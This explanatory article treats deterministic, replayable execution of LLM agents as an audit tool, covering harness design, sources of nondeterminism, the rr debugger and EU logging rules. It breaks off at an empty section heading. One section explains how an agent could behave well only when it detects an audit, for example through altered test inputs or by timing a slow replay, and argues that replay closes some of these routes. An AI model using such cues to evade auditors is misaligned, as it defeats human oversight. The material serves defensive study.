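# Deterministic, replayable execution as a safety property for automated software agents, and its costs

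## What it means for an agent's run to be deterministic and replayable

Deterministic, replayable execution means running software so that someone can later repeat a finished run from a record and get the same actions. Programmers have long used it to find bugs that appear once and then vanish. Now that language models issue refunds, edit code and move money, engineers also propose it as a safety measure, because it lets an organisation re-execute an automated agent's run and examine what the agent did step by step. The repeated actions must match the originals bit for bit, not just closely in meaning.

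A software agent runs a language model in a loop. The model only produces text, continuing it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a debugger for coding agents, divides an agent into the model, the tools, and a program that runs between them. Engineers often call that program the harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the harness as the part that translates the model's output into actions and the outcomes of those actions into inputs. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a single turn of the loop. The harness first assembles a context, which is everything the model will read. The model then chooses one action and names a tool for it. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context for the next turn. The task ends when the model replies without naming a tool.

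Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. It fetches an invoice from a mailbox, and two workers check it in separate threads, which are parts of one program that run at the same time. Worker A compares the invoice amount with the purchase order, and Worker B compares the bank account on the invoice with the supplier register. Each worker appends its finding to a shared list, which the model then reads. If neither worker found a problem, the harness sends the payment.

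### A run as a function of its inputs

Write $s_0$ for the agent's starting state (its instructions, memory and files) and $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_n$ for everything it reads after that, in order. The code is then a rule $f$ that takes the current state and the next input to a new state and, sometimes, an action:

$$(s_k, a_k) = f(s_{k-1}, i_k)$$

The program is deterministic if $f$ gives exactly one result for each pair. Two runs that start at the same $s_0$ and read the same $i_1$ then reach the same $s_1$, the same $i_2$ takes both to the same $s_2$, and so on to the same output. The starting state, the code and the ordered list of inputs therefore determine the whole run. A deterministic agent can still be wrong. If a faulty check makes it pay the wrong account, it will repeat the error on every run with the same starting state and inputs.

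It follows that if two runs of the same code from the same state differ, the difference came in through the inputs. The list has to be complete, and it includes things that few people would think of as input. A nondeterministic input is anything the program reads that its own state does not fix. One short run of the invoice agent contains nine of them:

| Step | What happens | Nondeterministic input | Source |
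|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness fetches a new invoice for €4,180 | The invoice file | Outside world |
| 2 | The harness writes today's date into the prompt | The time | Clock |
| 3 | The model proposes the two checks | The model's text | Sampling and model arithmetic |
| 4 | Worker A looks up the purchase order | The order database's reply | Outside world |
| 5 | Worker B looks up the bank account | The supplier register's reply | Outside world |
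| 6 | Both workers append their findings to the list | B finishes before A | Thread order |
| 7 | The model reads the list and proposes payment | The model's text | Sampling and model arithmetic |
| 8 | The harness draws a payment reference | A random number | Random numbers |
| 9 | The harness sends the payment and the bank accepts it | The bank's reply | Outside world |

Step 6 is the easiest to miss because neither worker reads anything new there. But the order in which the workers finish determines the order of their findings in the prompt at step 7, and the model may answer differently if that order changes. Everything the table leaves unmarked, such as comparing the two amounts or formatting the payment order, follows from the nine inputs and the code.

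### Where the variation enters

Sampling is the most visible source of variation between runs. At each token the model computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate, and the decoder, the routine that picks the token, turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy support agent with four candidate actions. At temperature 1, looking up the order has a probability of 0.64 and escalating the case 0.20, so about one run in five escalates. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the lookup rises to 0.87. The decoder draws using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by a starting number, the seed. One different token can change which tool the agent calls, and every later step then builds on a different history.

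The model's arithmetic, which comes before sampling, can also vary between runs. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can shift a score slightly. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing.

The order in which threads run can change the output of the ordinary code around the model. In *Recording and Replaying*, Hackett gives a small program in which ten threads each write their own letter five times into a shared buffer. Its five sample runs printed five different strings, even though no thread read any input from outside the program.

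Programs also read clocks and random numbers, often in places programmers hardly notice, such as when dating a prompt, naming a temporary file or numbering a payment. Enforcing a time limit also requires reading the clock. With a thirty-second limit on the supplier register, the run takes one branch if a reply arrives at second 29 and another if the same reply arrives at second 31.

The last of these is the outside world, meaning databases, web pages, banks and people. It reaches the model through the results of tool calls and through the documents and memories the harness retrieves when it assembles the prompt. Hydari and Iqbal note that in the second case the model call "is not actually repeated under the same conditions", even if the user typed the same words.

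The usual first remedy is to set the temperature to zero, so that the decoder takes the highest-scoring token, and to fix the seed in case any random draw remains. Both settings affect only sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of the remaining variation in hosted models to changing server load, which changes the arithmetic and shifts the scores slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change which one is chosen. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) also identifies silent model updates and the provider's replacement of low-level routines as causes. Microsoft warns that its seed parameter offers reproducibility only on a best-effort basis. Responses still vary with the same seed and the same reported back-end configuration, and longer responses generally vary more.

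Some models no longer support the settings. OpenRouter, which relays requests to many providers, tells its users that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 does not accept a temperature. A request that sets one still succeeds, but the setting has no effect. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, makes the same observation about current frontier models more generally. A log can therefore record a temperature of zero that the model never applied. Similarly, in experiments that Khatchadourian (2026) analysed in *Replayable Financial Agents*, the requests to Anthropic's models omitted the temperature, but the logs recorded it as zero.

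Even if the model were perfectly repeatable, seven of the nine inputs in the invoice run could still change.

### The recording boundary

Whether a computation counts as deterministic depends on where one draws the line around it. Hydari and Iqbal write the same model call in two ways. Leave the random number generator out, and the output $Y$ is a draw from a probability distribution. Include the generator's state $R$ as an argument, hold the weights, the context and the numerical environment fixed, and the output becomes a function with a single value:

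$$Y = D(P(\cdot \mid S), R)$$

Here $S$ is the agent's state, $P$ gives the token probabilities and $D$ is the decoding procedure. Both descriptions are of the same machine, but the second lists one more input. Similarly, Thinking Machines points out that a typical model server produces exactly the same outputs when it receives exactly the same set of requests from all its users, so its operator can fairly call it deterministic. But a single user, who neither sees nor controls the other requests, gets varying answers to the same request and can fairly call the server nondeterministic.

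A recording boundary is a line around a computation. The recorder saves everything that crosses into it, and a replay executes everything inside it again. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that places this boundary between a Linux program and the operating system's kernel. It saves what the kernel returns to the program, and on replay it gives the program those saved results without opening any files. It also records when it switches between threads, because the timing affects the program even though the switches bring in no data.

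In *R2*, Guo, Wang and colleagues instead let the developer choose the functions at which the line runs, subject to two rules. Every source of nondeterminism must lie beyond the line, and code on the two sides may not share variables that the recorder doesn't track. A badly placed line breaks the replay. If the recorder covers the function that opens a network connection but not the function that reads from it, the replayed program receives the old connection number from the log, then tries to read live from a connection that isn't open. An agent runtime that replayed "log in to the bank" from the record but ran "send payment" live would fail in much the same way.

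The position of the line also determines how much must be logged and how much can be replayed. When Guo and colleagues moved the line up from the general Windows interface to the interface of SQLite, a database library, the log shrank by up to 99%, but the replay no longer included the database's internal workings, so nobody could step through them.

For agents, the common choice is to draw the line between computation and inputs around the harness. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records each model call, tool call and routing decision, so the model's text counts as an input, just as the bank's reply does. For the invoice agent, this puts steps 3 and 7 outside the line. If the line also encloses the model, the model's text becomes part of the computation, and a replay must reproduce it from the weights, the seed and the exact arithmetic. If the line encloses the order database as well,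 the inputs include the database's starting contents, every change anyone else made to it during the run, and the bank's reply, because the bank is always outside the line.

A replay is reliable only if every input to the agent's run is recorded. Chawla and Koul warn that their method fails for a step that reads hidden state, such as a clock or a database, and that a nondeterministic call runs live if the developer forgot to mark it. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, forbids the agent's code to read the clock, random numbers or fresh identifiers directly, and supplies them through the recorded channel. A programmer can still break this rule, and the code will work normally the first time. The fault appears later as a divergence, the first point at which a replay differs from the record. If the invoice agent generated its payment reference without recording it, the replay would match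 the record until step 8, where it would produce a payment order with a different number.

### Replay, rerun and recomputation

"Running it again" can mean three different operations. Suppose an engineer wants to know why the invoice agent paid in the wrong currency, one of the six incidents that Chawla and Koul use as test cases.

Replay means running the code again with the recorded inputs instead of live ones. The harness receives the old invoice, date, model text and replies, with B's finding ahead of A's, and builds the same payment order. It calls no model and sends no money. The engineer can stop at any step and look at the currency field. If the replay matches the record throughout, then this code produces these actions when given these inputs. The match doesn't show what the model would do on another day. Nakajima applies determinism here only to a log that already exists, and says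 it is "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible". An agent can be fully replayable even if its model is erratic. A match also doesn't show that the recorded inputs were genuine, because a replay uses an invented bank reply in the same way as a real one.

A rerun starts the agent again live, with new model calls and tool results. Reruns show how the agent tends to behave, such as how often it gets the currency wrong, but they are weak evidence about one past run. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, treats re-running a hosted prompt a month later as a new experiment, because hosted models drift. The tools may have changed too, and a plain rerun cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effects of model drift.

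Khatchadourian compared 2,957 recorded executions of agents on two synthetic financial tasks and found that runs can reach the same decision through different tool calls. One configuration, Claude Sonnet 4 handling faulty data records, reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three trials ended in "quarantine", but only one included a call to escalate the matter to a human, a difference that comparing final answers would have missed. Agreement among a handful of reruns is also poor evidence that the next one will agree. If an agent independently gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs all agree 73% of the time and eight runs about 43%.

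The literature does not use these words consistently. Khatchadourian calls a repeated live execution a "replay", while three of the five replay modes in *NovaFabric* only inspect or score the record, without executing anything. When a vendor promises replay, it is worth asking which code runs again and where its inputs come from.

Recomputation means running only the language model again on a recorded prompt to see whether it gives the recorded output. For the invoice agent, that means resubmitting the prompt from step 7 and comparing the text. This tests whether the named model really produced the words attributed to it, which a replay assumes. Hydari and Iqbal set out the conditions under which two copies of a model must produce the same output. The copies need the same weights, tokenizer, decoding code and context, arithmetic that gives equal scores for equal contexts, and random number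 generators in the same state. Both copies then produce the same first token and append it, so their contexts and generator states still match and every later token is the same too.

Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed meets this standard and repeats its output exactly. For hosted models, he reports only the rate at which the repeated actions match. A mismatch with a hosted model could therefore mean either that someone altered the record or that the server load changed.

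## Why auditors want runs they can replay

Suppose the invoice agent has paid €4,180 into an account that nobody at the supplier recognises. The company's auditor asks the operator (the team or firm that runs the agent) for the log, which lists the invoice, the prompts, the model's text, the tool results and the payment. If the auditor can only read the log, they depend on the operator's honesty and on whatever the logging code saved. Replaying the run lets them test whether the log is accurate.

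### Finding a forged or edited log

In a replayable run, the starting state, the code and the recorded inputs determine the actions, so anyone who has all three can recompute the actions and check them against the log. If the operator changes the account number in the logged payment order, the replay produces the original number and no longer matches the log at that step. If the operator deletes Worker B's lookup in the supplier register, the replay still attempts the lookup but finds no recorded reply.

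Deletions like this are hard to find by comparing logs with each other. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two small local models three times on each of eight synthetic accounting cases, then removed tool calls from all 48 records in the same way. Each model's three records of a case still agreed perfectly. A check of the log format accepted every altered record, and a check for required tool names caught only half, because the tools removed from the others were optional. Comparing the altered records with a separate record, which the program wrote as each tool finished, caught them all. But both records came from the same process, so a fault that affected both would have gone undetected.

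A careful forger can produce a log that passes replay. The operator could invent a reply from the supplier register, run the harness on the altered inputs, and log the resulting payment order, so that inputs and actions match. If the model is outside the recording boundary, the operator can invent its text too. Hashes (short fingerprints computed from data) don't solve this because, as Khatchadourian notes, hashing a returned value establishes neither its source nor its correctness. An input can also be false without forgery, for instance if the register was out of date.

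A replay catches edits that are inconsistent with the code. To catch a forgery that is consistent with the code, the auditor needs evidence from outside the operator's control, such as the bank's record of the payment or a tamper-evident log that fixes each entry when it is written.

### Checking without trusting the operator

Anyone with the record and the code can replay the run, so nobody has to take the operator's word for the result. The closest precedent is reproducible builds. Most people install software as binaries, the machine-readable files a compiler produces from source code. Publishing the true source code does not protect them if an intruder on the build server has tampered with the binary. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, calls a build reproducible if anyone who starts from the same declared source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. If even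 one outsider rebuilds the program and gets a different file, there is reason to investigate.

To make their builds reproducible, software projects had to remove many of the stray inputs that also affect agents. Timestamps cause the most failures, because many build tools write the current date into their output. The usual fix is to use a date from the source code instead. The Linux distribution Debian began this work across its whole archive in 2013, and by July 2017 more than 90% of its packages built reproducibly. Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 17 experts for a study of attacks on open-source software. Ten rated the usefulness of reproducible builds as very high, but twelve rated the cost as high. The sample is small, but the ratings fit Debian's experience, in which the method worked but took years of effort.

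Builds are an imperfect comparison for agents because a build's inputs are mostly files that the person rebuilding can obtain independently. What the supplier register returned to an agent on a particular morning may exist only in the operator's record. A third party can therefore check the agent's computation but still has to trust whoever recorded the inputs.

Hatta points out that retraining a model is also not guaranteed to produce identical weights, even when the developer discloses the 17 components in the most complete class of release under the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. An auditor may therefore be able to confirm that certain weights produced a text, but not how the developer produced those weights.

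Coding agents come closer to the conditions of a build, since they work mostly on files. An open-source package called reproducible-trajectories tests a coding agent's trajectory, the complete log of what it read, edited and executed, against two criteria:

- **Edits:** Start from the version of the code that preceded the session and apply every logged edit. The resulting files must exactly match the ones that the session committed.
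- **Commands:** Execute every logged shell command again in the same directory. Each must print exactly the bytes in the log.

The check takes about 120 lines of Python and never calls the model. Applying the edits is a replay, but executing the commands is closer to a rerun, because they depend on the machine's current state. A command that prints the date will fail the check, and so will one that depends on a package that has since changed. These failures are useful because they reveal inputs missing from the log.

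Passing the edit test shows that the logged edits are enough to produce the committed files, but not who made those edits. A person could write them and log them under the agent's name.

### Analysing a run slowly, after the fact

ReVirt, a system from 2002, used replay to investigate computer break-ins. Ordinary system logs at the time covered too few kinds of events to reconstruct an attack, and an intruder who took over the operating system could delete or forge entries. ReVirt ran the whole operating system inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, and did its logging in the layer underneath. Even an intruder who replaced the operating system could not control the logging without also breaking into that layer.

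ReVirt logged the data that entered a virtual machine from outside, such as keystrokes and network packets, and the exact instruction at which each interrupt (a signal that makes the processor pause its current work) arrived. That was enough to replay the machine's whole history, instruction by instruction. In one validation run, with 15 million system calls and 55,000 virtual interrupts, the replay never deviated from the original.

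ReVirt's developers then tested it on an attack. They restored an old Linux flaw that an attacker could exploit only with lucky timing. Success depended on whether a certain file was in the memory cache, which depended on what other programs had done earlier. They repeated the attack until it worked, then planted a back door and a doctored version of the command that lists files. Trying the attack again live might have failed, but the replay reproduced the successful attack, and they could stop it at each stage and inspect the machine.

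Recording slowed the tested workloads by at most 8%, and a day of ordinary desktop use produced 0.2 GB of log. Running the workloads in a virtual machine slowed them more, by up to 58% for those that used the operating system's kernel heavily.

Replay also lets auditors analyze a run without time pressure. The replayed program reads its clock from the record, so an auditor can pause for an hour between two instructions, or attach a check that slows execution a thousandfold, without changing what the program does. The auditor can also run checks that nobody thought of at the time. If the company learns in December that the supplier register served stale data in June, the auditor can replay June's runs with a new check on how the harness compared account numbers. An ordinary log would help only if someone had chosen in June to record that comparison.

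### Changing one input to find a cause

An auditor can also experiment with a record by changing one input and rerunning the program with the others unchanged. Because the program is deterministic, any difference in its actions must come from that change. For the invoice agent, the auditor might put Worker A's finding ahead of Worker B's, or correct the account number in the register's reply, and see whether the payment still goes out.

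In practice, the experiment often needs a response that was never recorded. If the changed harness looks up a different supplier, for example, the record has no reply to that request. Khatchadourian warns that a fixed list of responses is insufficient if the agent makes different requests, so the experiment needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls. ReVirt had the same limit. An investigator could run new commands inside the replayed machine, but could not resume the replay from that altered state.

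If a change alters the prompt, the model has to generate new text. Unless the model's output is repeatable bit for bit, that text can vary randomly between runs, so the experimenter has to run each condition many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

Khatchadourian did this with a simulated banking assistant. A separate model, the gate, allowed each action the assistant proposed, blocked it or held it for review. In the case he selected, the assistant proposed granting a referral offer that had an expiry date. He varied the date shown to the gate, and kept or removed the assistant's written reasons for the action.

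One of the two gates tested allowed all 40 requests that gave no date, although it should have held them for review. When the date showed that the offer had expired, the gate still allowed 18 of 20 requests that included the assistant's reasons, but only 1 of 20 without them. The reasons seem to have influenced the gate, but removing them also shortened the input, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. It also covers only one task.

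Experiments like this partly answer the objection that a replay shows what happened but not why. An auditor can step through the harness's code and see which condition led to the payment. Rerunning the model with changed inputs can show which input made the difference, though not how the model used it. The model's own explanation cannot establish that either, because it is, in Khatchadourian's words, "observable output, not verified access to computation".

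### Why a replay cannot tip off the agent

A program might behave well only while someone is inspecting it. To do so, it has to detect the inspection from its inputs, such as an account name that looks like a test, an implausible date or unusually fast database responses.

A replay gives an agent only the inputs recorded during the live run, so it adds no cue that the agent is being audited. If the agent is deterministic and all its inputs were recorded, it must act in the replay as it did live, even if it was designed or trained to behave differently when audited.

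Replay does prevent an agent from faking its past conduct, but it covers only runs that have already happened. An agent that starts misbehaving on 1 January will pass every replay of its December runs, because each replay supplies a December date. If the auditor changes the date, the agent receives a new input, and something in the altered scenario could reveal that it is a test, allowing the agent to fake good behavior.

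The argument also assumes that the recorder captured every input. Code that can time itself against an unrecorded clock can detect a slow replay. The operating system has to prevent hostile code from doing this.

If the model is outside the recording boundary, the argument applies only to the harness. To extend the guarantee to the model, the auditor has to recompute the model's output under identical conditions.

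### Determinism is not a "safety property" in the formal sense

Calling deterministic execution a safety property usually means that it helps to keep a system safe. Computer scientists also have a stricter definition, from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \dots$, in which a program that stops simply repeats its last state. A property is a set $P$ of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to $P$. The set is a safety property if every execution outside it goes irreparably wrong within a finite number of steps:

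$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\,\beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the execution and $\beta$ is any continuation. "The agent never pays an account that is missing from the supplier register" is a safety property. Once the agent has sent such a payment, the run so far contains the violation, and no later event can undo it. "The agent eventually decides on every invoice" is not a safety property, because a decision may still come however long the invoice has waited. Alpern and Schneider call such requirements liveness properties.

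Determinism does not fit the definition because no set of permitted runs can express it. Suppose a set $P$ did, and take two runs, $t$ and $t'$, that have the same starting state and inputs but send different payments. A program that can only produce $t$ is deterministic, so $P$ must include $t$. By the same reasoning, $P$ must include $t'$. But then a program that sometimes produces $t$ and sometimes $t'$ would also pass, even though it is nondeterministic. An auditor therefore needs two runs to prove an agent nondeterministic, no matter how long the log of a single run is.

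Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, extended the theory to cover such cases. They call a run a trace and represent a system as the set $T$ of its traces. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems instead of permitted traces. One of their examples is observational determinism, a security policy under which a system must appear deterministic to a user who cannot see its secrets:

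$$\forall t, t' \in T:\; t[0] =_L t'[0] \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'$$

The subscript $L$ means that the two states, or the two traces, look the same to that user. If two runs look the same at the start, they must continue to look the same. For an agent, the formula expresses the determinism that replay needs if the starting state $t[0]$ includes the whole list of inputs and "looks the same" means "is equal in every recorded bit".

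Clarkson and Schneider classify determinism as a 2-safety hyperproperty, because finite pieces of at most two traces are enough to refute it. They prove that any 2-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of two copies of it running side by side. A tester can therefore feed two copies of the agent the same inputs and stop at the first action that differs. If no action differs, the result applies only to those inputs.

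The claim that a run matches its record is easier to check. The record already supplies one of the two traces, so an auditor can check a finished run with one replay. Once the record is fixed, the requirement that step $k$ of the replay produce the recorded action $a_k$ is an ordinary safety property, because any mismatch appears after finitely many steps and no later step can remove it.

If the code is deterministic and the recorder caught every input, a mismatch between the replay and the record proves that someone changed the record or that the auditor has different code. Without determinism, an honest record can also fail the check, so an operator who has tampered with the log can blame chance.

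### When an ordinary log is enough

Many audits don't need replay. An auditor can read a log to find out who approved a payment, for how much and when. Even in the experiment with deleted tool calls, an ordinary comparison of two records was enough to find what was missing.

A more detailed log would often help auditors more than re-execution. In July 2026 Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 synthetic financial cases. On average, 94–95% of a case's runs reached its most common decision. About two-thirds called the same tools in the same order as the case's most common sequence, but only 45–52% still matched when he also compared the tools' arguments and results.

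In one case, all three Sonnet runs called the same four tools in the same order and ended with a decision to escalate. In one run, the search of past fixes was worded slightly differently and returned nothing, while the other two searches found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. Logging the arguments and results, rather than only the tool names, would have revealed this difference without a replay.

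Unlike a detailed log alone, a replay tests whether the log is complete. If the log is missing an input that affects the agent's actions, the replay is likely to diverge from the original run during routine testing. Without replay, the gap can go unnoticed until an investigation needs the missing entry.

Khatchadourian's work on financial agents does not measure how useful replay is in practice. He says his earlier study does not establish whether richer records reduce debugging time or improve reviewers' decisions or results in production. The argument for replaying agents therefore relies on reasoning and on precedents such as ReVirt.

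### An agent can be repeatably wrong

That earlier study also shows that getting the same result on repeated runs is little evidence of quality. It used two tasks, each with 50 invented cases. In one, the agent investigated a suspicious transaction with tools for sanctions checks, customer profiles and risk scores, then chose to dismiss, investigate or escalate it. In the other, it handled faulty data records and chose to fix, escalate or quarantine them. Khatchadourian compared 12 configurations, each a model running one task through a particular provider. Local models ran each case eight times and hosted models three times.

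On the transaction task, the local model Qwen 2.5 7B repeated both its decision and its sequence of tools in all 50 cases. GPT-OSS 20B repeated its sequence of tools in 46 cases but its decision in only 43, so an agent can take the same steps and still reach different conclusions. Granite 3.3, a text-only baseline, scored 100% on every measure of agreement without calling any tools.

Some of the agreement may not come from the models. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's output, it filled in the last option on the list, "investigate" or "quarantine", and the logs do not record where this happened. According to the study's appendix, "a constant wrong answer has perfect agreement", so a model that produced unreadable answers every time would have looked perfectly consistent.

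Khatchadourian later measured agreement and correctness together, using the two banking gates. The generative gate was a general language model that he asked for a structured verdict. The typed-choice gate was a service that returns one of a fixed set of categories with probabilities. He wrote 36 scenarios around explicit rules, such as when an offer expires or what proves a customer's identity. Each scenario had one version in which the rules permitted the action, one in which they forbade it and one in which they required evidence that was missing. He ran each of the 108 versions through both gates three times.

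| Measure | Generative gate | Typed-choice gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of verdicts that agree with the most common one | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that match the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Versions with three wrong verdicts out of three | 9 | 46 |
| Approved although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| Blocked although permitted | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |
| Approved although forbidden | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |

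The more consistent gate was much less accurate. Not all of its mistakes were dangerous, since it never approved a forbidden action, and some mismatches in both columns are only between "block" and "review", both of which stop the action. The scenarios are artificial, so the percentages are not estimates of error rates in a real bank. But they are enough to show that giving the same answer every time doesn't mean a system is probably right.

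Replay makes errors easier to investigate but is not meant to prevent them. An auditor who can reproduce the €4,180 payment can find the faulty check, and a developer can then run the corrected code on the same recorded inputs. An error that appears in one run out of twenty, with no record of its inputs, is much harder to trace. Determinism can also help an attacker, who can expect that if an invoice gets past a deterministic check once, an identical one will get past it again in the same circumstances. Checking whether the agent follows the company's rules requires a separate test, with cases whose right answers are known in advance.

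### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its operation. According to a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), Articles 19 and 26 require both providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

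Article 12 requires records but does not mention replay, so an operator could comply without saving the model's full text, the tools' replies or the order in which threads ran. The guide *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Technical standards may fill in some of the detail, but the European standards on AI logging were still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025.

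Even the Act's most detailed list leaves out much of what a replay needs. It applies to certain biometric systems and requires the times of each use, the reference database, the identity of the people who verified the results, and the input data "for which the search has led to a match". It does not require the inputs of searches that found nothing, which an auditor would need to learn why a system had missed someone.

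The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into products under EU product-safety law from 2 August 2028. Paying a company's invoices does not obviously belong to any of these fields, so the duty may never apply to the invoice agent.

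The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, left the wording of Article 12 unchanged. Most high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order operators under its supervision to give access to their AI systems and explain them. It can also order them to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, though this can't recover inputs that the system never recorded.

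## Recording a program's inputs and replaying it exactly

The debugger rr records nearly every input to an unmodified Linux program. Mozilla began the project to investigate failures in its Firefox browser that appeared in one run but not the next. The tool runs on a standard Linux kernel and ordinary processors, and it can handle applications as large as Firefox, Chromium and LibreOffice.

Its design depends on processors being mostly deterministic. Given the same memory and registers (the small storage slots inside the processor), nearly every instruction gives the same result. The few exceptions need separate handling.

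### Capturing what the kernel returns

A program usually accesses files, networks and clocks by making a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel. For example, when the invoice agent reads the bank's reply, the kernel copies the bytes into a block of the program's memory and puts the byte count in a register. rr saves these changes to memory and registers.

To catch system calls, rr uses ptrace, a Linux facility for debuggers. The kernel suspends a thread when it starts a system call and again when the call ends, and notifies rr both times. rr then copies the results into its log. To do this, it needs a description of which memory each call may change, so O'Callahan and colleagues had to describe most of Linux's system calls one by one. The hardest was `ioctl`, a catch-all call whose meaning depends on the device. If a program makes a call that rr doesn't support, rr reports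 the problem, which is safer for an audit than an unreported gap in the log.

A few inputs reach the program without a system call. Linux normally lets programs read the time from memory shared with the kernel, so rr patches the code that does this to make a system call instead. The processor instruction RDTSC reads a time counter directly, and rr has the processor stop the program at each use to record the value. Another instruction, CPUID, can reveal which core the program is running on, so rr confines all the threads to one core to keep the result constant.

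Recording at this level would capture all nine inputs in the invoice run. The invoice, the two lookups, the bank's reply and a hosted model's text all arrive through network or file reads. The date and the random number normally come from the kernel, and rr sets the order in which threads run. The developer doesn't have to mark any of these as inputs, which they would have to do if they recorded at the level of model and tool calls.

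### Replaying without making the calls

During a replay, the program executes its own instructions again, but rr skips the system calls. rr sets a breakpoint at the recorded address of the next call, so that the program stops just before making it. Then rr moves the program past the call and writes the recorded results into its memory and registers, and the program continues as though the kernel had just returned them.

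According to rr's website, even memory addresses are the same in every replay, so an investigator who finds a suspicious value can note its address and look there again in the next replay.

Exact replay requires the original program. If a developer fixes a faulty account check and recompiles, the new version executes different instructions and soon stops matching the record. To test the fix against old inputs, the developer needs a recorder that works at a higher level and ignores these differences in instructions.

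### Running one thread at a time

Recording system calls doesn't capture everything that can vary when threads share memory, because the kernel plays no part in the threads' accesses to that memory. If two threads update the same list at once on different cores, the result can depend on which core reaches the memory first. Programmers call it a data race when threads access the same memory at once, at least one of them is writing, and nothing in the program, such as a lock, controls the order.

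rr solves this by running only one thread at a time. Two threads can then never access the list at the same moment, and the recorder only needs to save the points at which each thread's turn began and ended. While Worker A waits for the order database, rr lets Worker B run. rr also interrupts a thread that has been running for long enough.

One possible race remains, because the kernel could write the database's reply into A's memory while B is reading from it. To prevent this, rr has the kernel write the reply to scratch memory, then copies it to A's memory while no other thread is running.

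Making threads take turns can change how the program behaves. rr never captures bugs that appear only when several cores access memory simultaneously, though its "chaos mode" varies the scheduling to provoke more of the others. Someone hunting for a bug may therefore fail to reproduce it under rr. An auditor doesn't have this problem if the agent always runs under the recorder, because the recorded run is then the one that sent the payment.

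### Stopping at the same instruction

A system call occurs at a particular place in the code, so a replay can wait for the program to get there. But an interruption can come between any two instructions. It may be a signal, which is a notification the kernel can deliver at almost any time, or a thread switch made by rr. Suppose that during recording, rr interrupted Worker A halfway through adding its finding to the shared list and let Worker B run. If the replay switched slightly earlier or later, B could see a different list.

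Clock time can't identify the right moment because a replay runs at a different speed, so rr needs a measure of how far the program has progressed. Processors have performance counters, which count events such as completed instructions, but the instruction counts on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, are unreliable. If an instruction needs a page of memory that isn't ready, the processor abandons the instruction, the kernel prepares the page, and the instruction starts again, so the counter counts it twice. Whether this happens depends on the state of the machine, so two otherwise identical runs can end with different counts.

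In 2017, O'Callahan and colleagues found only one suitable counter on modern Intel processors, the one for retired conditional branches. A conditional branch is an instruction that jumps to another part of the code only if some condition holds, such as "there are more digits to compare". A branch is retired when the processor completes it. Processors often start instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, and the counter excludes any that are then discarded.

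Many instructions can run between two conditional branches, so the count gives only an approximate position. To make it exact, rr also saves the general-purpose registers and the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction. Suppose rr interrupted Worker A after 5,000,000 conditional branches, at address X. During replay, rr has to stop A when the branch count, address and registers all match the recorded values.

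The processor can raise an interrupt when the counter reaches a chosen value, but the interrupt often arrives dozens of instructions late. By then the program would have passed the right point, so rr sets the interrupt early:

1. It asks for an interrupt somewhat before the target, say at 4,999,900 branches.
2. When the program stops, rr sets a breakpoint at X and lets it continue.
3. Each time the program reaches X, rr compares the branch count and registers with the record. If X is inside a loop, this may take many attempts.
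4. When everything matches, rr delivers the signal or switches to Worker B.

Two different moments can have the same count and registers. For example, a loop that only adds one to a number in memory, with no conditional branch, returns to the same instruction with only that number changed. O'Callahan and colleagues found that such code was too rare to cause trouble in normal replay. But it caused failures when they used rr to run programs backwards, which requires many more comparisons, so they also compared some data from the stack, the memory where a program tracks its function calls.

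The method also depends on the processor counting branches exactly, because one extra branch among billions can make a replay fail. O'Callahan (2018) found an Intel processor fault that usually added one branch to the count when a program wrote a short block of memory close to an address the debugger was watching.

This sensitivity also makes the counter useful for detecting errors. Almost any change in the path a program takes through its code alters the count, so rr detects most divergences soon after they begin, according to O'Callahan (2016). An incorrect value that doesn't affect the path can go undetected for much longer. Two account numbers of equal length might take the invoice agent through the same branches, so an auditor should compare the payment message as well as check that the replay finished.

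### How much recording slows a program

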